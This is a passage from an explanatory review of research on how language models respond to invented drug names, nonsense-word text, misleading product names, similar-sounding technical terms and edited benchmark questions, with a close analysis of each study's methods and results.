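On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private test. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest losses were mostly answering from memory.

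GPT-3.5's score of 9% makes that conclusion doubtful. Random guessing would pick the new option about a quarter of the time, so GPT-3.5 chose it less often than chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in exams but rarely correct, so a model trained on many exams may have learned not to choose it. This is a surface cue, but it concerns the format of exams, so a model could avoid "none of the others" even if it had learned that neither midodrine nor atorvastatin treats hypertension.

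The ranking of the models is also suspicious. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, had the third-smallest percentage loss on the English MMLU, ahead of GPT-4o, although its final score of 29% was barely better than guessing. Some questions may also no longer have a clear right answer. If a question asks for the "best" treatment and that treatment is removed from the options, the second-best becomes a reasonable choice.

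Researchers could measure how much a model avoids "None of the other answers" by replacing a wrong option with that phrase and leaving the correct option in place. If the model chose the phrase far less often than it had chosen the wrong option, it would probably be avoiding the phrase. This comparison would give a baseline for judging the original result.

The evidence on contamination is mixed. The larger average loss on MMLU is consistent with models having memorised a public test, though the two tests also differ in their subjects. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report larger losses in each test's original language, which a model is more likely to have seen. But their average losses are slightly larger in translation, at 58% in Spanish against 57% in English for MMLU, and 50.2% in English against 49.8% in Spanish for the private test.

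The two models the study classes as reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, had the smallest losses on the English MMLU. Such models can check the options one at a time before answering, as this task requires. Many 2026 models work this way, so the study's average loss is probably a poor guide to how they would do.

### Sentences with almost no familiar words

Wang and colleagues replaced a few terms and defined each one. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of a passage's content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with random pronounceable strings, without defining them. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed", numbers, and small grammatical words such as "if" and "the". The result resembles Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

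One passage explained the relationship between federal and state law in the United States. After the rewording, one sentence began "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, translated this as "If a state law conflicts with federal law", exactly as in the original. It recovered the whole legal principle but described the example as being about warnings on cigarettes instead of labels on medical devices.

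No single sentence contains enough information to recover the original words. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could describe a man doing almost any action to almost any object. But each sentence rules out some possibilities for the others. In the legal passage, something called a "phlaint" comes in two kinds, one has priority over the other, and something happens to the weaker kind when they "lyss". Few subjects fit that pattern, and once a model has identified the subject as law, it can use legal information from its training to fill in the rest. When the sentence about the "zawk" appeared in a full paragraph of nonsense, it was translated as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

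Models can also learn a little from using invented words. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a model play *The Gostak*, a text adventure whose vocabulary is almost entirely invented. When a command failed, the game displayed "That's not a dape I recognise". After ten minutes of play, the model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command, though many of its other definitions were vague.

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested the translations more systematically. They gave GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. To score each translation, they used a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, with 1 meaning identical. The translations averaged 0.59 against the originals, compared with 0.43 against random passages of the same genre.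 They also tried removing other information:

| What the model saw | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Content words replaced with nonsense words | 0.589 |
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Nonsense words, with most punctuation removed | 0.560 |
| Nonsense words, with auxiliary verbs such as "must" also replaced | 0.558 |
| Nonsense words, with auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
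| Nonsense words, with capital letters and numbers removed | 0.476 |

Using "BLANK" did not make the translations worse on average, even though it hid when the same word occurred twice. Removing prepositions, or capitals and numbers, made them much worse, so the model was relying heavily on grammar and on whatever facts remained.

The models often identified the subject without the keywords, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only match familiar technical words to familiar answers. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas still call this pattern matching, but of a more abstract kind, and they argue that people think in much the same way.

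Nouns were among the hardest words to recover, and rare words were harder than common ones. This matters for technical questions because technical terms are mostly rare nouns. The similarity scores are also crude, because a translation that gets the gist right and most details wrong can score the same as one that gets the gist wrong and some details right. Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models succeeded, while other models trained to follow instructions did badly and those without such training couldn't do the task.

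### Recognising the text or its subject

A model might also recognise a passage it has read before. Lupyan and Yang got their best result, a similarity of 0.99, with an extract from *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in the training data. To test the effect of memory, they compared nine published passages with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The published passages scored 0.69 on average and the essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.75), but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage for familiar texts.

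Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used material too new to have been in the training text, including an article about American football that they tested on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it got both teams wrong and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". It produced the kind of statement that football writers make but misrepresented this writer's opinion of the player.

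Even an unseen text can describe something the model already knows. One of Lupyan and Yang's unpublished essays begins by introducing Chow Mo-wan, a film character who moves into an apartment with his wife. In the nonsense version, his name was "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", yet the model's translation called him Chow. Grammar can't supply that name, so the model had probably recognised the plot of *In the Mood for Love*, the well-known film in which Chow appears. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the state as Massachusetts when it saw the legal passage with every content word blanked out. It may have remembered the passage, which came from a published study, or a real dispute over Massachusetts's rules on cigarette advertising, which reached the Supreme Court in 2001.

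Recognising a film from the grammar of an essay about it is still remarkable, and a model couldn't do it through word association alone. But it requires knowledge of that film, so a model that can do it won't necessarily be able to reason about a subject that is new to it.

### Invented treatments in medical evidence

The instructions in Lupyan and Yang's study told the model to suggest specific meanings and not to give up. In medicine, filling a gap with a plausible meaning can be the wrong response. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with 203 questions about clinical trials. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and came with reports of the relevant trials. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of four things:

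- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a poison or an illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The nine models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, and several much smaller ones. All nine models could also answer "uncertain".

When the models were not given the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. When they were given the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment, whatever had replaced it. Instructions to be sceptical had little effect. Even with these instructions, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points when a replacement was used instead of the real treatment.

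The models' written reasoning rarely contained objections either. One response calculated the benefit of a "ladder" for people with HIV by subtracting the percentage in the standard group from the percentage in the ladder group. Another gave a flat, absorbable material as a possible meaning of "SIM card". When the treatment was a poison, up to 80% of responses from models given the reports gave no indication that anything was wrong.

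Models sometimes restored a missing treatment without saying so, much as GPT-5.1 restored missing words. One question without reports compared "Mustard gas to 14 weeks" with a short course of two HIV drugs, nevirapine and zidovudine. GPT-5-mini answered as if the question had asked about a longer course of zidovudine, and didn't mention mustard gas. Although this reconstructed the original question well, it was a poor reply to someone who had typed the new one.

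Mo and colleagues also studied how Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, processed a report in which "toaster" replaced the name of the treatment. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal numbers for each word. After about six mentions, the classifier labeled "toaster" a treatment. This didn't happen when the word appeared in unrelated medical sentences, so the change depended on how the report used the word.

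### When to follow the text

The models were right to base their answers on the trial reports, even when the treatments had invented names. A model that rejected "blirbex" because the name was unfamiliar would also reject a real drug released after its training. A reader who has never heard of blirbex can still say what a trial report found about its effect on patients' blood pressure. The models' answers are evidence that they can also reason about a treatment from its role in the text, without recognizing its name.

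A model should be more cautious when a real drug appears in an unexpected role, but doctors do find new uses for old drugs, so good evidence should be able to change its answer. The name of an everyday object, such as "ladder", is more likely to be an error in the text. It could also be a nickname, since researchers often choose programme names that spell ordinary words. The model should ask what the word means or state its assumption.

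Following the text is dangerous when acting on the answer could harm someone. A substance's name doesn't always show whether it would do harm, because some poisons are also medicines. Doctors use arsenic trioxide to treat a form of leukaemia, and British hospitals give patients heroin, under the name diamorphine, for severe pain. Mo and colleagues therefore added "toxic dose" to the names of substances that can kill in an overdose. Any doctor would question a report that recommended a toxic dose of cocaine.

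The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so "higher" could be an accurate summary of a false report. But the models could still have added a warning, because they wrote a rationale before each multiple-choice answer and could answer freely in another version of the test. The results were similar in both formats.

Mo and colleagues gave two of the smaller models explicit warnings, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, about implausible or dangerous evidence. The models mentioned the problem more often but still tended to accept the evidence. The risk is greater when a chatbot searches for its own sources, because the user may never see the report behind the answer.

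## Names that look or sound like known technical terms

An invented name such as "blirbex" doesn't resemble the name of any particular drug, so a model has to infer what it refers to from the surrounding text. "Dimicillin" is also invented, but it ends like ampicillin and amoxicillin, so anyone who knows those two drugs will suspect it's an antibiotic before reading anything else about it.

### What the end of a drug name reveals

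That suspicion is reasonable, because drug names follow a system. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a list of 655 affixes, each with a definition and an example. Names ending in "-pril" belong to one family of blood-pressure drugs, and names ending in "-olol" to another. The ending of a real drug's name is therefore strong evidence of its class, but it is no evidence that the drug exists, since anyone can add "-cillin" to random letters.

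A pharmacist asked about dimicillin would probably say that it sounds like a penicillin, but that the name is unfamiliar and may be a mistake. That reply would be sensible even if dimicillin turned out to be a new drug. A model that describes the drug's uses and side effects without that caution is presenting a guess about its class as knowledge of the drug.

### Ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto

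In *What's in a Name?*, the study that linked reliance on endings to the rarity of a drug, Mo and colleagues tested how models respond to such names. For nearly every affix, they paired the AMA's example drug with two invented names. For ampicillin, "dimicillin" keeps the real ending but has an invented stem, while "dimiglimto" has the same stem and an invented ending of the same length. The names differ only in their endings, so if a model accepts dimicillin as a drug more readily than dimiglimto, the ending is responsible. They also searched Google for the invented names to make sure that none belonged to a real medicine.

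The ten models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The others were Gemini 2.5 Flash and six small models, three of them with extra medical training. Each model did two tasks:

- **Multiple choice.** The question was "What is dimicillin?" The options were the definition that fits the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug".
- **Open question.** The model had to say whether dimicillin was effective for a condition that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the answer treated dimicillin as a real medicine. Its verdicts matched human ones in 92% of 300 checked cases.

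In both tasks, the models treated names like dimicillin as real drugs more often than names like dimiglimto. On the multiple-choice task, the larger models were more likely to pick the definition that fitted the name's ending. That may only show that they have learned the naming system better. The task also had no "I don't know" option, and a careful reader might hesitate to say that a drug with a plausible name doesn't exist.

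The open question is a better test because it lets the model express doubt. The medical models Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B did worst on it, often accepting all three kinds of name, including those like dimiglimto. Naming a suitable condition may have encouraged the models to accept the drug, but they also described invented drugs as real when asked only "What is dimicillin?" The ending "-cillin" could even lead models to take "tablecillin" for a medicine, despite the everyday word "table".

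In tests of three models by Mo and colleagues, few of the answers that accepted an invented drug expressed any doubt about it. When Gemini 3 Flash treated a name like dimicillin as real, it expressed uncertainty 1.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% when it described real drugs. The rates for invented drugs were higher for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (27%) and Meditron3-7B (34%), but those two models hedged about as often on real drugs.

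Models instructed to think through the evidence and give a short rationale before answering accepted fewer invented drugs, but also rejected slightly more real ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models being more reluctant to accept any name, though Mo and colleagues describe the added errors on real drugs as modest.

It is less clear whether a given ending produces the effect consistently. Mo and colleagues tried each ending with ten different invented stems on two of the small models. In the main text, they report that few endings worked consistently, but in an appendix they describe consistent effects as widespread in OLMo-3. In both places, they report that the strongest endings mostly belong to cancer drugs that block a specific protein, such as PARP inhibitors.

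### Dividing the credit between affix and stem

A model that answers a question about ampicillin correctly may know the drug or may have used the ending. To separate the two, Mo and colleagues replaced each part of the name in turn and recorded how likely the model was to give the expected answer. Suppose the results for one drug are:

| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem | ampicillin: 0.90 | ampiglimto: 0.25 |
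| Invented stem | dimicillin: 0.70 | dimiglimto: 0.20 |

The whole real name raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, a total of 0.70. The method divides this total into three parts:

1. Adding only the real ending raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.70, a gain of 0.50.
2. Adding only the real stem raises it from 0.20 to 0.25, a gain of 0.05.
3. If the two gains simply added up, the full name would reach 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.75. It actually reaches 0.90, so the other 0.15 depends on having the right stem and the right ending together.

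Dividing each part by the total gives its share. If *w* is the probability for the whole real name, *a* for the real affix alone, *s* for the real stem alone and *n* for neither, the formulas are:

- affix share = (*a* − *n*) / (*w* − *n*) = 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71
- stem share = (*s* − *n*) / (*w* − *n*) = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 0.07
- whole-name share = (*w* − *a* − *s* + *n*) / (*w* − *n*) = 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21

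The shares always add up to 1, apart from rounding. Mo and colleagues average each share over ten sets of invented parts. They then assign the drug to the part with the largest share if that share is at least 0.1 larger than the next. Otherwise, the drug counts as mixed. The drug in this example would count as dependent on its affix.

The researchers first check that the model reliably distinguishes the real name from the fully invented ones. They subtract the standard deviation of the total from its average, and if the result is 0.1 or less, they class the drug as having no signal.

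A model can know a drug well and still have a high affix share. Suppose it knows ampicillin thoroughly but also knows that "-cillin" marks a penicillin, so that dimicillin gets 0.88 instead of 0.70. The affix share rises to 0.97 because the ending alone is almost enough to answer a question about the drug's class. Testing for knowledge of ampicillin itself would require a question whose answer differs among penicillins, such as whether stomach acid destroys the drug.

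### The counts for 653 drugs

The method needs the model's internal probabilities, so Mo and colleagues applied it to three small open models. Meditron3-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra medical training. The table shows how many of the 653 drugs fell into each group.

| Main source of the response | OLMo-3, multiple choice | OLMo-3, open | Qwen2.5, multiple choice | Qwen2.5, open | Meditron3, multiple choice | Meditron3, open |
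|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affix | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 | 204 | 39 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 | 9 | 23 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 | 152 | 97 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 20 |
| No signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 | 242 | 474 |

All three models depended on the affix for more drugs in the multiple-choice task than in the open one, probably because the multiple-choice task asks for the drug's class, which the affix at the end of its name encodes. The models also did well in that task when they relied on the affix. OLMo-3 gave the highest probability to the right definition 87% of the time for affix-dependent drugs and 88% of the time for those in the whole-name group.

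Ai2, the institute that built OLMo-3, interprets the model's "no signal" group (51% to 59% of the drugs) as drugs for which the model showed no real sign of knowledge. This fits the multiple-choice results, where the model favoured the right definition for only 24% of these drugs, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

However, "no signal" doesn't always mean that the model doesn't know the drug. A drug also falls into this group if the model's responses vary a lot. For example, an average difference of 0.40 between the real and invented names would count as no signal if the standard deviation were 0.35. A model that accepts every name also produces no signal. This explains most of Meditron3's 474 "no signal" drugs in the open task, since the model leaned towards "Yes" for 91% of them. Qwen2.5, without the medical training, had only 258. The extra training seems to have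 made the model worse at telling real drugs from invented ones, though it didn't have the same effect on multiple choice.

### Missing explanations and borrowed facts

Models rarely mention the ending when they explain their answers. Mo and colleagues asked the three models to explain their multiple-choice answers for 70 affix-dependent drugs and for versions of the same names with invented stems. With the real names, the models chose the right class in 172 of 210 answers but mentioned the ending in only seven of those. With the invented stems, they chose the class that matched the ending in 109 answers and mentioned the ending in 22.

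Mo and colleagues interpret the explanations as justifications added afterwards that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. The invented names provide better evidence for this than the real ones, because a model can't have learned facts about a drug that doesn't exist. With a real name, a model might have learned facts about the drug itself and have no reason to mention the ending. When OLMo-3 chose the matching class for an invented name, it mentioned the ending in 12 of 26 cases, while Meditron3 did so in two of 42.

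An answer about an invented drug often contains facts about a real one. Mo and colleagues checked 70 responses that treated an invented drug as real, and found information about real drugs in 55 of them. Of those 55, 33 also contained made-up claims. Responses often presented the invented name as another name for an existing drug and then described that drug.

Models can also confuse real drugs that have similar names. Antazoline is an antihistamine used in some eye drops for allergic conjunctivitis. When asked whether it works for that condition, OLMo-3 replied that it isn't a standard treatment and described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. The model also warned people with hypertension against antazoline, but that warning applies to naphazoline.

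Antazoline's affix share was 2.27 and its whole-name share was −1.52. An affix share above 1 means that invented names ending in "-azoline" were more likely to get a "Yes" than antazoline itself. Mo and colleagues use "Yes" as a sign that the model treats the drug as real. But the question was whether the drug works, and OLMo-3 answered in effect that antazoline is real but doesn't work well. The extreme scores may therefore partly reflect OLMo-3's error about what the drug does.

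The shared ending may not be the only cause of the mix-up. Some eye drops contain both drugs, so a model could also confuse them because their names appear together in medical text. The naming system also allows "-azoline" for both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels, so the ending alone doesn't show which kind antazoline is.

In another example, OLMo-3 credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with the trials and targets of better-known drugs ending in "-ciclib". But it also gave seliciclib the code name ABT-199, which belongs to venetoclax, a leukaemia drug with a different ending. Mo and colleagues judged the model's descriptions of minocycline and zolpidem, two drugs with high whole-name shares, to be correct, but the zolpidem answer mentions a slow-release version called "Zolpimistine", which is apparently invented. Four examples from one small model can't show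 how often the problem occurs.

### Chinese medicines with misleading names

A name can also mislead by mentioning something the product doesn't contain. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 220 traditional Chinese medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. Other names are true but incomplete. Saiga Horn Capsules contain saiga antelope horn and nine other ingredients.

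The eight models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven small ones, five of them with special training in Chinese medicine. They got most of the products' ingredient lists wrong. One of the specialised models, for example, named saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on product names. They give examples of models reading names literally but don't count them, and they also report errors that don't follow from the names. One model included liquorice in 153 of its 220 lists, though only 55 of the products contain it. Another listed ten ingredients, none of them tea, for a tablet made entirely of tea leaves. These errors look more like guesses based on which ingredients are common. Measuring the effect of names would require comparing the models' answers for products with misleading names and products whose names don't indicate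 any ingredients.

In a second test, the models had to say whether a list of ingredients was correct. Half of the 220 lists were correct, and in the other half the researchers had replaced 50% of the ingredients at random. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct lists accepted (of 110) | False lists accepted (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 76 |
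| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 110 | 110 |
| BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 110 | 110 |
| HuatuoGPT2-7B | 18 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 46 | 0 |
| Llama3-Chinese-8B with the pharmacopoeia | 110 | 39 |

Two of the models in the table answered "Yes" every time, so we can't tell from their results how they interpreted the names. DeepSeek-R1-7B was the exception to the generally poor results. It rejected more than half of the correct lists but never accepted a false one, which would be very unlikely by guessing. It may have recognized some of the products, or detected that the random replacements didn't belong with the other ingredients.

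Giving Llama3-Chinese-8B the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. The prompt for this version also warned the model not to take product names literally and to be careful with common ingredients, so the entries may not account for the whole gain. Even with this help, the model accepted 39 false lists.

### Invented bacteria, diseases and tests

Scientific names for bacteria have two parts, a genus and a species, so an invented name can easily include one real part. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models from 2023 to 2025 on 200 invented names. Some were pairs of English words ("Amber Field") and some were wholly invented Latin ("Solispira lumina"). Others combined a real genus with an invented species ("Mycobacterium ferrum") or the reverse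 ("Temporibacter coli").

The models had to rate how much they knew about each species, or answer "NA" if the name wasn't real. On average, they gave invented names some other rating 33.6% of the time, but the models varied widely. GPT-5 answered "NA" for 97.5% of the invented names, the smaller GPT-5-nano for 99.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B for only 8%. By 2025, some models could reject nearly all of the invented names when the instructions included that option.

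The average also includes some fairly mild errors. An answer claiming "limited" knowledge of Mycobacterium ferrum counted as wrong, although the model may well have recognized the genus and taken the species for a recent discovery. An answer claiming "extensive" knowledge would be harder to defend.

The exact instructions mattered for some models. Llama 3 8B accepted 98% of the invented names with a short prompt and 97.5% with a longer prompt that offered "NA" for names that weren't real. It accepted 74% with a third prompt that also described how much published research each rating required.

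A name can also look like a drug's because of where it appears in a document. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can recognise fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models have mistaken the names of Pokémon, the creatures in a Japanese game series, for real drugs in medication lists. Few Pokémon names end like drug names, so the models probably took them for drugs because they were in a medication list.

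Omar and colleagues (2025) placed one invented detail in each of 300 medical questions. According to the news article *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*, the details included a blood test for "serum neurostatin", a "cardiac spiral sign" and "Helkand Disease". Six chatbots accepted or elaborated on the invented details in 50% to 82% of cases. One chatbot described Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

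All three names follow familiar medical patterns. "Neurostatin" joins two common medical word parts, doctors call many findings on scans "signs", and many disease names include a surname. These patterns may have made the invented details more convincing, but testing that would require a comparison with names that follow no medical pattern. The rest of each question was also realistic, which could have led the chatbots to accept the invented detail.

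A one-line warning in the prompt cut the errors "nearly in half", according to Eyal Klang, one of the researchers (quoted in Medical Economics, 2025). Halving error rates of 50% to 82% still leaves errors in roughly a quarter or more of the answers. Lowering the temperature, which makes output less random, had no real effect. This suggests that accepting the detail was often the chatbots' most likely answer.

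Medical style can also make false information more persuasive to models. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models with more than three million queries. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that the models were especially likely to accept fabricated information when it appeared in the formal prose of a hospital discharge note. The study tested false claims in general, not only invented names, but models would also be more likely to accept a fake drug name if it appeared in a doctor's note.

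Counting how often models accept an invented name also leaves out how much harm their answers could do. An invented reference for a treatment that doesn't exist wastes a dentist's time, but invented instructions for carrying it out could injure a patient. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and graded the errors by whether they affected treatment, practical arrangements or only the reader's knowledge.

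### Real terms that sound alike

The invented names in these studies have no correct meaning for a model to miss. Real terms that resemble each other pose a different problem, because a model that confuses them may give a perfectly good answer to the wrong question. Such pairs are common in technical fields:

| Terms | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| hydralazine / hydroxyzine | a drug that lowers blood pressure | an antihistamine for itching and anxiety |
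| ileum / ilium | the last part of the small intestine | the largest bone of the hip |
| dysphagia / dysphasia | difficulty swallowing | difficulty with language |
| alkane / alkene | a hydrocarbon with only single bonds | a hydrocarbon with a carbon–carbon double bond |

No published study seems to swap one term for the other in pairs like these and check whether the model's answer changes correctly. A few studies come close. Ismailov and Asanova used "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes" in versions of one programming exercise, but the task in the last two versions was unclear. Tran swapped similar-sounding words such as "their" and "there", which a reader can correct without any technical knowledge. The antazoline error looks like confusion between similar names, but the two drugs also have related uses.

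*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages, in part with misspelled medical terms and confusing abbreviations. It measured how similar a model's answer to the altered question was to its answer to the original. This works for misspellings, which should leave the answer unchanged, but it would give the wrong result if hydralazine were swapped for hydroxyzine, a different drug, because a model that ignored the swap would get the best score.

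Speech recognition produces many swaps of this kind. Stengel (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Industry Specific Jargon*, gives the example "Please create a BOM". To an engineer, "BOM" means a bill of materials, the list of parts needed to make a product. YouTube's automatic captions and the voice input of Google's Gemini both transcribed "BOM" as "bomb". A speech recogniser uses both the sound and how likely each word is, so it can replace a rare technical term with a common word that sounds the same.

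Stengel tested three speech recognisers on recordings from aviation, medicine and finance. Their F1 scores for recognising technical terms were as low as 43.5% in medicine. F1 falls when a system misses terms the speaker used or writes terms the speaker didn't use. Giving an audio-capable language model a list of expected terms improved the score by up to 20.9 percentage points. But Stengel scored the transcripts, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would notice an error such as "bomb" and recover the intended question.

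A direct test of whether models confuse similar terms would need questions that make sense with either term and have a different, definite answer for each. "What is hydralazine mainly used to treat?" would work, because changing the drug to hydroxyzine changes the answer from high blood pressure to itching or anxiety. Researchers would first have to check that the model can define both terms. Otherwise a wrong answer might only show that the model had never learned the rarer one.

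The test would also need a control for ordinary mistakes. The wrong options for the hydralazine question could include the use of hydroxyzine and the use of a drug that is about as common but has a very different name. If the two options are otherwise equally plausible and name similarity has no effect, a model that gets the question wrong should choose each about equally often. Suppose that in a set of such questions it chooses the similarly named drug's use 12 times and the other drug's use three times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time, so similarity would be a likely cause.

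Researchers should test each pair of terms in both directions, because a model may be more likely to mistake a rare term for a common one than the reverse. Spelling and sound also need separate tests. "Ileum" and "ilium" sound the same and differ by one letter, so researchers couldn't tell from errors on that pair whether spelling or sound caused the confusion. For spoken questions, they could give the model the recording, a correct transcript and the speech recogniser's transcript. If the model answers correctly only from the correct transcript, it probably understands the term, and the error arises in the conversion from speech.

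Some questions should contain context that conflicts with the term. If a doctor asks for the usual dose of hydroxyzine to lower a patient's blood pressure, the best reply is to ask whether they meant hydralazine. A model that silently corrects the name may guess right, but the doctor would not learn of the mistake and might repeat it on the prescription.

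## Small edits that change what is asked

Most studies of rewording count a changed answer as a failure, so a model can pass by always giving the well-known answer to the original question. A fair test therefore needs edits that change the answer as well as edits that preserve it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes such a test for school maths problems that a model can already solve. Each problem gets two new versions. One is a paraphrase, and in the other a program adds a small amount, usually 1 or 2, to one of the numbers. A model that works the problem out should change its answer only when the number changes, while a model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer both times. The edited problems need checking, because adding one can leave a question with no whole-number answer, as when four children share 13 biscuits instead of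 12.

### Fifty programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova drew 50 problems at random from a collection of LeetCode exercises. They removed the examples and input limits from each problem, so that these wouldn't contradict the edits, then changed the text up to ten times in a row in one of three ways:

- deleting some of the words
- replacing a common noun with an obscure technical term
- replacing a word such as "max" with another, such as "min", that changes the task

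GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted every version twice, once with the function's original name and once with the neutral name `solved`. To save money, the researchers gave three reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 in thinking mode) only the obscure terms and the changed words, with the name hidden. The six models, all current in mid-2025, wrote 11,853 programs in total.

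The researchers ran the programs on LeetCode's original tests, so a pass means that the program still does the old task.

| Edit | Still passed, original name kept | Still passed, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Common nouns replaced with obscure terms | 56% | 46% |
| Words such as "max" replaced with "min" | 46% | 34% |

The models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit, so deleting words did almost no harm while the function kept its name. The paper puts the final loss at 90% of the text, but it also describes each step as deleting 10% of the remaining tokens, which would leave about 35% after ten steps (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Either way, the function's name and inputs survived, and a name such as `longestPalindrome` nearly describes the exercise by itself. Ismailov and Asanova regard the high pass rate as a fault, but a programmer who had to answer a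 garbled copy of a well-known exercise in code would probably solve the well-known exercise too.

Keeping the function's name is more of a problem when a word has changed. If "maximum" becomes "minimum" in the text but the function is still called `findMax`, the prompt contradicts itself, and a programmer might suspect that the text is wrong. Hiding the name removed the contradiction and cut the share of old solutions from 46% to 34%. Some of that drop may have another cause, because the name also gives useful information about the task. Hiding it also lowered the pass rate after deletions, where there was no new task to adapt to.

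The 46% combines problems with one changed word and problems with as many as ten, so it isn't the chance that a model overlooks one reversed word. By the tenth change, most of the non-reasoning models passed the old tests less than 30% of the time. With obscure terms, the first replacement lowered pass rates by 25 to 35 percentage points, and they then levelled off at around 50%.

The reasoning models were no more responsive to the edits than the other models. They passed the old tests 4.0 points more often when the edits involved obscure terms and 1.6 points more often when they involved changed words, though the 1.6-point difference could easily be chance.

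### Problem 434

A pass is hard to interpret, as Problem 434 shows. In this segment-counting exercise, "characters" became "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes", but the models' programs did not change. Ismailov and Asanova interpret this as the models returning to a memorised solution.

For the text "unhappy cats", the original program returns 2. The text contains four morphemes: "un", "happy", "cat" and the plural "s". But the exercise is to count unbroken runs, so a program that returned 4 would be wrong. If each written word is a run of morphemes and a space ends the run, the answer is still 2. This reading also works for phonemes, but less well, because speakers don't usually pause between words. Someone who took "phonemes" literally could argue that "unhappy cats" is a single run.

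The old program therefore answers one possible correction of an odd question. If the models made a mistake, it was leaving that correction unstated. One reasoning model restated the definition as a sequence of "non-space characters (morphemes)", which treats the new word as another name for the old one without indicating that this is a guess.

In an example from *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced "the" with "doormat" in a model's own answer to a question about the number of letters in the English alphabet. The model, Qwen2.5-14B (2024), gave the right number, 26, and added that "doormat" seemed to be a typo. It wrongly attributed the word to the user, but readers could see what it had assumed. A comment in the code for problem 434 could also have shown readers the assumption behind that code.

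Ismailov and Asanova also compared the reasoning models' explanations before and after the edits, with a program that scores how much two texts differ (0 means the same wording). Hiding the function's name raised the typical difference to about 0.24. Once the edits had introduced ten obscure terms, a quarter of the explanations differed by roughly 0.35 or more. Yet over half of the explanations that changed by at least 0.30 came with programs that still passed the old tests.

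The researchers conclude that changes in the explanations are noise and don't show that a model has understood the new task. This is a fair warning against trusting an explanation just because it uses the right vocabulary. But a model that correctly decided that "graphemes" made no difference would also write a new explanation and keep the old code. They also don't report a noise floor for the explanations.

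### Writing tests for the new task

A program that fails the old tests hasn't necessarily solved the new problem. It may contain a bug, or the model may have been unable to solve the original problem either. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that they had no tests for the edited problems and that some of these may have had the same solution as the originals.

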